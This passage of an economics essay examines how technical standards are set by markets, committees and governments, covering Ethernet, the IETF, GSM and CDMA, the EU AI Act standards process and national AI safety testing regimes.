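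The strategy won Microsoft the browser market but not control of the web's formats. Simcoe and Watson partly credit the World Wide Web Consortium, which published common specifications, and the Web Standards Project, whose public "acid tests" showed which browsers followed them.

Microsoft supported some open standards. It gave its own ActiveX technology to a standards body, much as Xerox did with Ethernet. A firm's position on one standard therefore doesn't reliably predict its position on another.

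### Access and control

Companies on both sides of a dispute tend to call their standards open. Farrell and Simcoe note that users generally take "open" as a promise of future competition between platforms, while platform leaders tend to mean access to a technology without control over it.

Ethernet could fairly be called both open and proprietary. Anyone could read the 1980 specification, and by 1982 dozens of companies were building products to it, but its sponsors kept control of the design and the patents. When Olivetti asked to join the design team, Bell refused and said it could comment once the specification was available. Digital Equipment Corporation, Intel and Xerox's *The Ethernet A Local Area Network* (1980) states in its first disclaimer that publication grants no licence to Xerox's patents. In August 1982, Bell signed a letter to a newspaper that called the technology "proprietary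 to Xerox", four months after he had prepared Olsen to promote Ethernet as open.

The simplest test of who controls a standard is who can change its text. If only the sponsor can, it can add whatever suits its next product, and everyone else has to catch up. Knowing about a change early can be nearly as valuable as being able to make it. Some economists argue that Intel opened the part of USB 2.0 that makers of keyboards and printers needed, but delayed details of how the standard connected to Intel's own chipsets. Others cite USB as a case of a leader sensibly giving up control. Farrell and Simcoe use the disagreement to show that a sponsor's motives are hard to read, which is a good reason to look at its powers instead.

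It also matters who owns a standard's name and sets the conditions for using it. Anyone may be free to copy the code, but a copy that can't use the familiar name may struggle to find users. Licences can restrict copies too. Amazon built its Kindle Fire on an altered version of Google's Android. Google's licence agreements contained terms against such versions, and European regulators fined Google heavily for those terms.

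The third thing to check is who employs the maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept. A foundation can own both the text and the name while a single company pays most of the maintainers, and membership lists won't show this. The number of accepted changes from outside the sponsor is more useful to know, as is whether outsiders have ever got a change accepted against the sponsor's wishes.

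### What to expect from AI firms

These incentives suggest that AI developers will open the standards that connect their models to outside tools and data. A model becomes more useful with every database and booking system it can reach, and its developer charges for the model, so the developer gains if connections are cheap and plentiful. Toolmakers may worry that a protocol owned by one developer will later favour that developer's models. That gives the owner a reason to hand the protocol to a foundation, as Anthropic did with MCP. This prediction would be wrong if leading developers instead paid toolmakers to work only with their own models.

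Developers will probably be less willing to standardise whatever makes customers stay, such as past conversations, saved preferences and the instructions a company has written for its agents. Letting customers take these with them helps newcomers and hurts the market leader. A firm may well change its position as its market share changes, so what it supported while small is a poor guide to what it will do later. If the market leader offered a complete export in a format its rivals could read, that would be strong evidence against this prediction.

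Common safety tests make results easy to compare, which hurts any developer that expects to look worse than its rivals. Today's leader might welcome the comparison, but it can't be sure of leading next year. So developers will probably share test methods more readily than they accept a common pass mark or let outsiders publish the scores. A developer that can't prevent a common test may still look for a lenient certifier.

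Some developers will have reasons to promote their own tests. If the industry adopts a test, the developer that wrote it has a head start, which is a form of D. A developer with a large testing staff might also favour demanding tests that smaller competitors can't afford to run, much as Intel favoured a complicated chip. Such tests could still be good, so a commercial motive is a reason to check them carefully but not to reject them.

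## How committees agree on standards, and why they are slow

The makers of 56K modems settled their contest in a committee at the ITU. Many industries go to a committee first, so that firms can argue about a design before they have products and customers that depend on it. The argument can take years, largely because of how committees define agreement.

### The power to block

Most standards bodies require consensus. The American National Standards Institute defines this as more than a simple majority but not necessarily unanimity, and members must consider every objection and try to resolve it (quoted in Simcoe 2010, *Standard Setting Committees*). The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's protocols, asks for "rough consensus". The chair of each working group judges whether the group has reached it, which usually takes the agreement of well over 51 per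 cent of the active participants.

A determined minority can therefore block a standard, or at least delay it. If two camps back rival designs, they may end up in what economists call a war of attrition, where the result depends on which camp gives up first.

Suppose two equally matched firms are deadlocked. Each month of deadlock costs each firm *c* in engineers' time and lost sales, and the firm whose design wins gets *v* more than the firm that concedes. *v* is the same as D in the previous section.

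Suppose *c* is 1 and *v* is 10. A firm that holds out for another month loses 1 for some chance of winning 10. If it thought its rival's chance of conceding that month was better than one in ten, it would hold out, and if it thought the chance was worse, it would concede at once. The deadlock can continue only if each firm has about a one-in-ten chance of conceding in any month. The chance that at least one concedes is then about one in five, so the deadlock lasts five months on average. In general, the expected delay is *v*/(2*c*), so reducing *v* to 5 would shorten it to two and a half months.

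Doubling the prize, *v*, from 5 to 10 also raises the share of deadlocks that last more than a year from less than 1% to about 9%.

On average, neither firm gains anything from the fight. If *v* is 10, each firm has an even chance of winning it, so its expected winnings are 5, but it also spends an average of 5 on waiting. Cheaper meetings don't help either. If *c* falls by half, the deadlock lasts twice as long on average and costs just as much.

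The formula does not account for a firm conceding immediately because it knows its rival can hold out longer. It also leaves out that committee members can improve their designs while they talk, or win over opponents with a technical compromise or a cheap patent licence. Simcoe's own model includes both design improvements and concessions. Some delay is worthwhile because a better design may turn up, but it becomes excessive when members gain privately from winning and concessions are an inefficient way to compensate the losers.

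### Committees compared with markets

*Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares a committee with a market in which firms commit to designs without talking to each other. The market produces a common standard if one firm commits first and the others follow, but firms that commit at the same time may choose different designs.

In their model, a committee is slower than the market but more likely to produce a common standard, and it does better overall even after allowing for the value of speed. A mixture of the two does better still. Firms negotiate, but any of them can stop and commit to its design in the market, which presumably ends some stalemates. The 56K contest was such a mixture, since both camps were selling modems while the ITU worked on a compromise.

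The committee's advantage depends on how valuable a common standard is. In the earlier example where the network effect was only 0.01, toolmakers were better off split between two protocols, so they would have gained nothing from months of negotiation.

### What slowed the internet's standards body

The IETF began in 1986 with mostly academic and government researchers. People from private companies made up about half of its participants in 1993 and more than 80 per cent by 2001. Simcoe used this change to test whether commercial interests slow a committee down.

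Commercially important standards may also be technically harder, and would take longer anyway. To account for this, Simcoe compared standards with the informational and experimental papers that IETF working groups also publish. These papers go through the same procedure, but nobody has to follow them, so firms have little reason to fight over them. If a working group was slow because its subject was difficult or its chair was lazy, both types of document should have been delayed.

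Between 1993 and 2003, standards took 774 days on average and the other documents took 595. Simcoe's main result is how this 179-day gap changed with the share of companies on a working group's mailing list, nicknamed the "suit-to-beard" ratio, since the gap alone might only mean that standards need more work. The gap widened by 7.8 days for each additional percentage point of private-sector participation. That share rose by about 30 points over the period, which gives 234 days, or roughly eight months.

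Simcoe estimated the effect at 5.4 days a point when he instead compared documents from the same working group, and at 12.3 days when he allowed for controversial standards being downgraded to informational papers. The effect was largest for applications and the transport protocols just beneath them, where companies were inventing new products. It was smaller in the lower layers of the internet, which had largely settled before the companies arrived.

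The eight months are the estimated extra delay that came with commercial participation. They don't measure the full effect of requiring consensus, because Simcoe had no market process to compare with the committee. The delay may not have hurt users. In earlier drafts of the paper, standards that took longer also received more citations, perhaps because long arguments improve standards or because people argue longer about the important ones. Multiplying 7.8 days by the share of company staff on an AI committee would be a mistake, because the figure comes from compatibility standards in one organisation with unusual rules.

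The IETF stayed together despite the extra conflict. Weyrauch and Winzen's *Internet fragmentation, political structuring, and organizational concentration in transnational engineering networks* traces who wrote IETF documents together from 1969 to 2018. The network grew to around a thousand authors a year, and the average author went from about one co-author a year to about four. The paper finds no consistent sign that engineers were sorting themselves by country or political system.

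They did find that six firms, including Cisco, Huawei, Nokia and Ericsson, increased their combined share of authors from about a quarter in the early 1990s to more than 40 per cent in 2018. Co-authorship data cover only those who stayed and wrote, so they can't show how many smaller firms gave up. Still, fewer firms can come to control a committee without it splitting, and anyone who looks only for a split would miss that.

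### OSI and TCP/IP

The best-known defeat of a formal committee is ISO's loss to TCP/IP, the set of protocols the IETF maintains. In 1977 ISO began work on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a complete family of standards for connecting computers of any make. Governments, telephone companies and most large computer makers supported it. TCP/IP came from researchers funded by the US Defense Department, whose network, the ARPANET, switched to it on 1 January 1983. ISO published its seven-layer reference model in 1984, and many of the protocols for those layers came later still.

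By the early 1990s TCP/IP had become the de facto standard, even though the US government had told its agencies to buy OSI products. Engineers concluded that working code beats committees. In 1992 David Clark, a leading internet engineer, summed up the IETF's creed as "rough consensus and running code".

The contest between TCP/IP and OSI was between two committees, since the IETF, which oversees TCP/IP's standards, is also a committee and works by consensus. But the IETF tried things out before it endorsed them, and early users of TCP/IP could find its faults by running it. OSI's delegates had to settle many disagreements on paper, where it was easy to keep everyone happy by adding another option.

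TCP/IP also had help unrelated to how it was standardized. The Defense Department made the ARPANET's users adopt it and paid for a version that went into Berkeley Unix, an operating system popular with universities. By the time OSI products were ready, TCP/IP already had users and benefited from network effects, as any early leader would. We can't tell from one case how much of its victory was due to good engineering practice and how much to a publicly funded head start.

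IBM's Systems Network Architecture was running in large companies from the 1970s, well before most OSI products existed, but like OSI it lost to TCP/IP. It belonged to one manufacturer, so openness probably mattered along with early working software. Some of the formal committees' work is still in use. Secure websites identify themselves with certificates in the X.509 format, which comes from the ITU and ISO.

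The lesson applies fairly well to agent protocols, because developers find out the same day if two agents can't exchange messages. It applies less well to safety tests. A bad test of whether a model can help build a weapon still runs and produces a score, and its developers may not learn for years that the score meant little. Running code usefully shows that people can carry out a test, but people still have to argue over whether the test measures the danger.

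### Europe's AI committee

In May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for it. The request covered ten areas, including risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. These standards are for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, while the largest general-purpose models come under a separate code of practice. The Commission must assess a standard and cite it in the EU's Official Journal before companies that follow it get the legal presumption described earlier.

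A joint committee called JTC 21, formed in June 2021, is responsible for the work. Experts join through their national standards bodies, and some organisations take part as partners or liaisons. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports 195 eligible participants in a spring 2025 survey.

CEN-CENELEC describes this as the widest participation ever in European AI standards. But *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), based on interviews with 23 organisations that develop AI, including Mistral and Helsing, describes an imbalance of participation and influence in the committees. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) argues that civil society has little or no say. Outsiders cannot easily judge, because only participants receive the committee's minutes and list of members. The European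 Ombudsman has questioned the Commission about this.

The committee has repeatedly missed its deadlines. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) gives April 2025 as the original deadline. The committee also missed an extended deadline of August 2025, and the projected delivery moved to the second half of 2026, although the Act's high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026. Individual drafts have also slipped. The draft on logging was due to go to national bodies for comment in February 2025 but went in May 2026, according to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*.

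In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up work on the standards, aiming to have them available by the fourth quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) sets out two main measures. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in the enquiry, the round in which national bodies first comment and vote, could skip the second, formal vote. Comments from the enquiry would then be left for the next version of the standard. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus.

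EN 18286, on how a company should organise its quality management, was the first standard to reach the enquiry, and it couldn't use the shortcut. Its enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. ETUC reports that the draft drew 1,288 comments and failed on both the number of national bodies in favour and the share of the population they represent. The committee set aside five days in London in March to deal with the remaining disputes.

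The shortcut may even have contributed to the failure. Under the usual procedure, a national body with doubts can support a draft in the enquiry and still oppose it in the formal vote. If the formal vote might be skipped, the enquiry may be its last chance to insist on changes.

The revised draft went to a formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard in July, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it with the words "This standard changes everything." Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date it took legal effect, after the Commission cited it.

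That was 41 months after the Commission's request. Less than five months passed between the end of the enquiry and the end of the formal vote, and the committee spent part of that time answering comments, so skipping the vote could have saved a few months at most. The enquiry opened about 29 months after the request, so faster drafting would have helped much more.

Most of the other standards the Act needs were still unfinished. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, listed 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development, including those on risk management, cybersecurity, bias and data quality. CEN's catalogue gives May 2027 as the publication date for the logging standard, well past the boards' target.

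JTC 21's output faintly resembles the pattern in Simcoe's comparison. The committee published technical reports on conformity assessment, data governance and sustainability in 2024 and 2025, but its own standard with legal force arrived only in 2026. This may reflect a war of attrition, since technical reports aren't binding and so leave less to fight about. But they are also easier to write, and a handful of documents is weak evidence for either explanation.

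The delay has other explanations. The Commission blamed it largely on a shortage of technical expertise, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The committee also had to start work before the text of the law it was interpreting was final. Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes heated debates over working methods and rules of participation, but these were not obviously about whose product would benefit.

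The model does help explain why the starting date of the high-risk rules matters. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to tie that date to the availability of standards. A company that expected the rules to be expensive would then have gained from each month without a standard. In the formula its *c* would be negative, so it would never have a reason to concede. The amending law, which the European Parliament and Council of the EU (2026) adopted in June 2026, removes that incentive by setting a fixed date. If the standards are not ready by then, companies will have to comply without the guidance they were promised.

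The European process has also added to the number of standards. ISO and IEC already had a management standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, and European bodies were considering whether to adopt it. But ETUC notes that ISO/IEC 42001 is not intended to give companies the legal presumption under the AI Act, which EN 18286 is meant to provide. A company that sells worldwide may therefore want both, even though their requirements overlap a good deal.

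### Dividing the work

In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Oxford researchers Roberts and Ziosi propose that formal standards bodies stop trying to keep up with AI development. They interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, with bias in language models as their main example. ISO standards take 18 to 36 months to write, and one interviewee thought a newcomer would need more than 18 months just to become comfortable with the process. Attempts to include more people slowed the process further, because new members reopened questions the committee had almost settled.

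Roberts and Ziosi propose that ISO and similar bodies handle "trailing-edge" matters, where good practice is fairly well established, and leave "leading-edge" tests to industry consortia and government AI safety institutes. A formal standard might require a developer to test each model for dangerous capabilities, keep records and have an outsider review the results. A safety institute would write the tasks and scoring rules, and could replace them whenever a new model made the tasks too easy.

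They considered two alternatives. The first was for newer organisations to replace the formal bodies, as the IETF did for the internet. But companies needed internet standards to make their products connect, whereas products can work without safety standards. The pressure to adopt safety standards therefore has to come from outside, and formal bodies already have ties to the regulators and certifiers who could apply it. The second was to use ISO's existing fast-track procedures. These are still slow compared with AI development, and they allow less scrutiny, so a company could more easily push through a text that suits it.

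The division of labour looks sensible for saving time, but whether a model passes often depends on the detailed specification. "Test for dangerous capabilities" is easy to agree on because it rules out so little. If a consortium of developers writes the tasks and sets the pass mark, it will make the contested decisions, and civil society may have even less influence there than in JTC 21. Roberts and Ziosi themselves found that civil society groups, small firms and countries in the Global South struggle to take part in formal bodies, while some large technology companies place experts on several national committees at once.

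Some disagreements will also remain no matter how much technical detail a standard includes. One interviewee pointed out that a standard based on the American "four-fifths" rule, which compares the rates at which groups are selected for a job, would be illegal to use in Britain. A faster institution could write a separate test for each country sooner, but it couldn't reconcile their laws.

Referring to outside tests in European standards also creates a legal difficulty. If a standard cites a dated edition, only that edition counts, so a test from 2026 would stay in force even after it no longer suited newer models. If the standard gives no date, the latest edition applies automatically, so a consortium could change what the law in effect requires without a vote by anyone else. One option would be to let the institute or consortium update the test tasks freely but require public approval for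 changes to the pass mark.

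## Standards imposed by governments and large buyers

A government or a very large customer can make a standard a condition of doing business, while a standards committee has to persuade its members. Imposing a standard may be quicker, but the result depends on whether the chosen standard is a good one.

### How to impose a standard

Legislation is the most direct way to impose a standard. Since December 2024, the EU has required new phones sold there to charge through a USB-C port. Apple, which had used its own connector on iPhones since 2012, switched to USB-C in 2023.

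A government can also set conditions only for what it buys. This doesn't always establish a standard. The US government told its agencies to buy OSI products, but TCP/IP won anyway. A private company can do the same if its suppliers depend on its business. In 2003 Walmart told its hundred largest suppliers to put radio tags on pallets and cases by January 2005. Many met the requirement by sticking the tags on just before shipping and changing nothing else, so they gained little from it.

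Governments had an extra source of power over mobile phones. They controlled the radio spectrum and often set the technical standards too (*Wireless Infrastructure* (2015)). An operator can't run a network without frequencies, so it has to accept any standard that comes with the licence.

Trade pressure can also force a standard on another country. *The Evolution of Markets Under Entry and Standards Regulation* (Gruber and Verboven, 2000) describes an American complaint about Japan's own analogue phone system. Foreign firms had little reason to make handsets that worked only in Japan. To settle the dispute, Japan licensed a second operator that used a more international system.

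### Speed against information

Gandal (2002), in *Compatibility, Standardization, and Network Effects*, gives two main arguments for a mandate. In theory a regulator can act quickly, and everyone is certain to end up on the same standard. A mandate can also end a deadlock. In the earlier example of two firms fighting over a prize of 10, the expected delay was five months, and a regulator who promised to choose within a month could cut it to one.

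The firms would still want the prize, though, and with an even chance of winning 10, each could justify spending up to 5 on lobbying the regulator. They might therefore spend the money they saved by not waiting on lobbying instead. Gandal lists lobbying among the drawbacks, along with weaker competition on price and technology. Firms also tend to know more than regulators about costs and what a technology will soon be able to do.

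A regulator that sets a standard early does so without some useful information that would emerge later. Japan's government chose a standard for high-definition television early. The United States let designs compete for longer and, in the view of most industry experts, got a better system. A mandate also exposes everyone who must use the standard to its flaws, as happened with GSM's weak cipher.

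### GSM and the American free choice

Second-generation (2G) mobile phones, the first digital ones, are a good test of these arguments because Europe and the United States took opposite approaches. Both had also just reversed their approaches from the 1980s, when the American regulator required a single analogue system nationwide, while European countries used several and travellers had trouble using their phones abroad.

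*Standards in wireless telephone networks* (Gandal, Salant and Waverman, 2003) describes how Europe adopted a common digital standard for mobile phones. In 1982 an association of European postal and telephone authorities set up a working party to design the system, which became GSM. A European directive required member states to reserve spectrum for it, and in 1987 operators from 13 countries agreed to deploy it. Europe had more than a million GSM users by the end of 1993. The United States did not finish its first auction of licences for the new digital band until March 1995, and it let the winners use any of the recognised technologies.

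The first GSM networks took about ten years to open after the working party began. A committee designed the standard, and governments mainly made it hard to avoid adopting.

American carriers chose among four digital systems. By 2003, three of them (CDMA, TDMA and GSM) had nearly equal nationwide coverage, although no rule required it. Gandal and colleagues argue that a common standard matters much less in such conditions. The networks were connected, so customers could call people on any of them, and a handset with nationwide coverage on its own network didn't need to work on a rival's. Manufacturers bore most of the extra cost of making several kinds of equipment, and some travellers could not use their phones abroad.

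### What the statistics show

Gruber and Verboven compared mobile phone adoption in 140 countries between 1981 and 1997. They modelled adoption as an S-shaped curve and estimated how policy changed the growth rate. Competition between analogue systems slowed growth by roughly 5 to 15 per cent, but competition between digital systems had no significant effect. Gruber and Verboven suggest that the benefits of a single digital standard roughly equalled those of competition to build better ones. However, digital service was only a few years old in most places when their data end.

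Koski and Kretschmer (2005), in *Entry, Standards and Competition*, studied 2G in industrialised countries from 1991 to 2000 and found that countries with a single mandated standard launched sooner. They estimate that such a country was about 4 to 27 times as likely to launch in any given year as a similar country without a mandate, depending on the version of the model. Some of the difference may be due to Europe's incompatible analogue systems, which gave it more reason to hurry than the United States had.

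Koski and Kretschmer also report that 2G phones spread faster under a single standard, even though prices were higher. They suggest that operators with incompatible systems cut prices to build a customer base, because customers find it costly to leave later.

Both results are fragile. The effect on adoption is significant only after corrections for prices and launch dates. Taken literally, the price estimate would mean that a single standard raised prices more than 200,000-fold, which is impossible. The model also includes a separate term for each country, which is hard to distinguish from the effect of a policy the country rarely changed.

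Other differences between countries complicate the comparison. In the United States, Canada and, until 1999, Mexico, customers paid for calls they received, which probably discouraged some people from getting a mobile phone, whatever the standard. Nokia, a leading maker of GSM equipment, also helped to fund the research. The evidence that a mandate brought an earlier launch is therefore stronger than the evidence that it changed take-up or prices.

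### What competition produced

The main argument for the American approach is that it gave CDMA a chance. GSM gives each call its own time slot on a radio channel. CDMA lets calls share the same frequencies at the same time and uses codes to tell them apart, which usually fits more calls into the same spectrum. The first announcements promised about twenty times the capacity of existing digital systems. According to Gruber and Verboven, this raised suspicions that the real aim was to delay sales of a rival. European carriers could not have chosen CDMA, but in the United States it became credible when large carriers such as Bell Atlantic and Nynex committed to it.

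Both main third-generation (3G) designs, including Europe's choice, WCDMA, were based on CDMA. Europe therefore benefited from competition between standards that it had not allowed at home. If every large market had mandated GSM, CDMA might never have had enough customers to show that it was viable.

*Evolving Technologies and Standards Regulation* (Cabral and Salant, 2009) explains why a single standard can reduce research. Suppose two firms share a standard, and an improvement by either is worth 60 to each of them. A firm that spends 50*p*² on research has a probability *p* of success. Each firm's effort is wasted if the other succeeds, so each does best by choosing a 37.5 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 61 per cent.

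Now suppose the firms keep separate standards until one makes the improvement, and then share the better standard. A firm that succeeds alone can bargain for 90 and leave 30 for its rival. If both succeed, each gets 60. Each firm now aims for a 56 per cent chance of success, and the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 81 per cent. Each spends more than twice as much on research but ends up about 3 better off on average. Both should therefore accept a period of incompatibility if it costs each less than that.

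If a government requires all developers to use the same AI safety test, they could have less reason to pay for a better one.

Europe tried to repeat its GSM success with 3G. Its telecommunications standards body weighted members' votes by their European turnover, which favoured European manufacturers. Gandal and colleagues suggest that these firms preferred WCDMA because the rival design, CDMA2000, would have given existing CDMA suppliers a head start. After American pressure, the EU formally allowed other designs. But Cabral and Salant report that national regulators allocated frequencies in a way that made CDMA2000 difficult to deploy, and that no firm deployed it.

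An imposed standard can start badly and still win if enough large markets stick with it. By January 2003, CDMA2000 had almost 32 million subscribers worldwide, while WCDMA, Europe's choice, had 160,000. Gandal and colleagues warned that this choice might prove very costly. But WCDMA overtook CDMA2000 later in the decade, and most CDMA2000 carriers eventually moved to LTE, a fourth-generation (4G) system from the same standards group as WCDMA.

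### Can one large country do it alone?

China has tried twice to impose a standard of its own. WAPI was a Chinese security method for wireless networks, meant to replace the one used in Wi-Fi. In 2003 China announced that wireless equipment sold there would have to use it. Only selected Chinese firms received the encryption details, so a foreign manufacturer would have needed to partner with one, possibly a competitor. The US government treated the rule as a trade barrier, and in April 2004 China postponed it indefinitely. ISO's members rejected WAPI as an international standard in 2006. Phone makers later added it for the Chinese market alongside ordinary Wi-Fi, which remained the standard people used.

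TD-SCDMA, China's own 3G standard, got further. The ITU recognised it in 2000, but China didn't issue 3G licences until January 2009, partly to give the technology time to mature. The government then assigned a different standard to each of its three state-owned operators and gave TD-SCDMA to the largest, China Mobile. By the end of 2013, China Mobile had more than 60 per cent of the country's mobile customers but less than half of its 3G customers. Almost no foreign operators adopted TD-SCDMA. But Chinese firms gained experience that they later used in TD-LTE, a version of 4G that operators abroad also adopted.

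A large state can keep its own standard going for years by ordering a company it owns to use it. Making foreign firms adopt the standard is harder, because their governments can retaliate. A national AI safety test needs far less support than a mobile phone standard, because the state has to find skilled testers and get access to the models, but nobody has to build special handsets or base stations.

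### Where governments stand on AI testing

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, and the European Commission can fine developers that don't. The Act does not specify the tests, and the European standards committee has been working mainly on other kinds of AI systems.

The United States relies on voluntary agreements. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, has testing arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says these tests focus on cybersecurity and on biological and chemical risks.

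On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing. According to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026), the order is a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump rejected hours before the planned signing in May.

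Developers may not feel entirely free to refuse. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" but notes that it sets up substantial machinery for reviewing models. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law says the administration governs AI mainly through security policy, procurement and similar means. A company that hopes to sell to the government therefore has a reason to cooperate.

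The White House said on 3 August that its voluntary AI testing framework was ready, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*). Conner could not establish which models it covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

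Britain's AI Security Institute has agreements to test models from OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind before release, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. The institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and none remained when OpenAI released the model. But the institute cannot impose its decisions, and most of the models it tests come from American companies.

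Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants a broader international agreement. His office announced on 30 November 2026 that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. "Independent checks" could mean anything from a shared test to a promise that each country will run its own tests.

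China writes many of its national AI standards through a committee called TC260. Under its 2024 security requirements for generative AI services, a developer must test its model on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a test bank, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The test covers discrimination, privacy, and content that could undermine state power or the socialist system. A later TC260 framework has a separate tier for advanced models, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026).

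China and the United States have also begun talking about AI. In May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Axios reported in September that the US had announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Neither the protocol nor these later measures amount to a common test for AI models.

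### Will rival blocs produce rival tests?

The argument that they will has five premises:

1. Governments see the most capable models as a matter of national security, so they won't rely on a rival's assurance that a model is safe.
2. A government that won't rely on a rival's results will develop its own tests.
3. It will keep important parts of those tests secret, to hide what it knows and to stop developers from training models to pass.
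4. Tests that governments develop separately and partly in secret will differ in method and pass mark.
5. No outside pressure is strong enough to bring the tests together.

The claim about national security looks right, now that the head of the NSA decides which American models count as frontier models. CEPA adds that governments don't want to depend on classified American assessments, so even allies distrust each other to some extent.

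A government that distrusts another country's test results can repeat the same test instead of designing a different one. Distrust makes countries less willing to rely on each other's results, but they can still share a method. Korea and Singapore, for example, have run joint tests of whether AI agents leak data.

Governments can share a testing method while keeping their tasks secret, although secrecy makes this harder. Two governments could agree on how many attempts a model gets at a hacking task and how to score them, then each write their own tasks. Exam boards do something similar when they write different exams for the same syllabus.

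There is already some agreement on which models to test. GCSP reports that South Korea, China and a draft American bill all use a reference point of around 10²⁶ operations of training compute. But the EU's threshold is ten times lower, and a compute threshold doesn't determine how a model is tested. China's tests for political content will almost certainly stay different, because answers that fail them may be acceptable elsewhere.

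Exporters are the most likely to push for common tests. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* argues that uniform evaluations would make it cheaper to operate across borders, even if some countries required them and others did not. If five governments each tested a model for 30 days, one after another, the developer would wait five months. Testing at the same time would cut the wait to one month, but the developer would still have to support five teams and respond to five sets of findings, which a large company could afford more easily than a small one.

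Exporters push hardest for compatible standards in the markets where they want to sell. The WAPI rule met strong American opposition because it threatened American sales in China. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models there, so they would gain little from a test that the Chinese government accepted. Chinese developers reach many foreign users by publishing models that anyone can download, which usually doesn't require a foreign government's approval. Commercial pressure will therefore probably bring American, European and other allied tests closer together, but it is much less likely to do the same for American and Chinese tests.

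Shared fears might do more to bring governments' standards together. A GCSP opinion piece lists four dangers that recur in national policies: AI-enabled cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators can't control. But governments that share these fears may still test for the dangers differently.

Some of these dangers would be easier to test for jointly than others. Governments want hacking tools for themselves, so a joint test could reveal what each of them can do. They share an interest in keeping biological weapons from terrorists, but detailed test questions could be dangerous. Rivals may do better to start by testing whether a model resists being shut down, which would reveal much less sensitive information.

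*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) recommends that like-minded countries agree on safety thresholds among themselves. For a group that includes both the United States and China, it suggests incident response plans, which should build trust without requiring agreement on how much risk to accept. The incident channel announced in September 2026 is a small step toward such plans. If American and Chinese institutes ran the same test on the same model and published both results, that would be much stronger evidence against the argument from rival blocs.

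## Translators between rival standards

Markets, committees and governments can all produce a common standard, but products built to different standards can work together without one. A converter can translate between the standards, or a product can support several at once, which is called multi-homing. For example, a laptop may have separate sockets for USB, HDMI and Ethernet.

If every pair of standards has its own two-way converter, *n* standards need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 converters, so six standards need 15. If each standard instead translates to and from a common form, six converters are enough, and adding a seventh standard takes one more converter instead of six.

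The drawback is that every message is translated twice. Anything the common form can't express is lost, even if the standards at both ends have a field for it.

### Why cheap conversion weakens tipping

Among the hundred toolmakers with different tastes, where the network effect was 0.2, a lone supporter of protocol X would get 12 by staying on X and 29.8 by joining the other 99 on Y, so it would switch.

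With a free converter that preserves 95 per cent of the benefit of dealing with someone on the other protocol, each user of Y is worth 0.19 to a toolmaker on X. The lone supporter gets 12 + 0.19 × 99 = 30.81 by staying, so it stays, and the market no longer tips. With these numbers, a converter has to preserve about 90 per cent of the benefit to make staying worthwhile.

*Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces* (Farrell and Saloner, 1992) found that markets without converters are often inefficient, but that converters can make matters worse. Suppose all hundred toolmakers use Y, but only ten of them prefer X. A converter that preserves 90 per cent of the benefit lets the ten move to X, where each gets 30 instead of 29.8. The other ninety now reach those ten through the converter, so each drops from 31.8 to 31.6. The ten gain 2 in total, and the ninety lose 18.

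### Nintendo's lock

Farrell and Saloner also found that a firm that is the only supplier of a technology may have a reason to make conversion costly. Nintendo went further in the 1980s and put a lock on its games console. According to Judge Rader (1992) in *Atari Games Corp. v. Nintendo of America Inc*, the console and each authorised cartridge contained matching chips, and the console would not run a cartridge that didn't send the right signal. Atari Games' licence allowed it to release only five new games a year for the console and banned multi-homing by requiring it to keep those games off rival consoles for two years.

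Atari's engineers peeled the chips layer by layer but couldn't fully decipher the program inside. Atari then got a copy from the US Copyright Office by falsely claiming that it was being sued and needed the program for its defence. It used the copy to build a chip whose signals worked just as well as Nintendo's. But a court ordered Atari to stop exploiting Nintendo's program, and the appeal court upheld the order in 1992.

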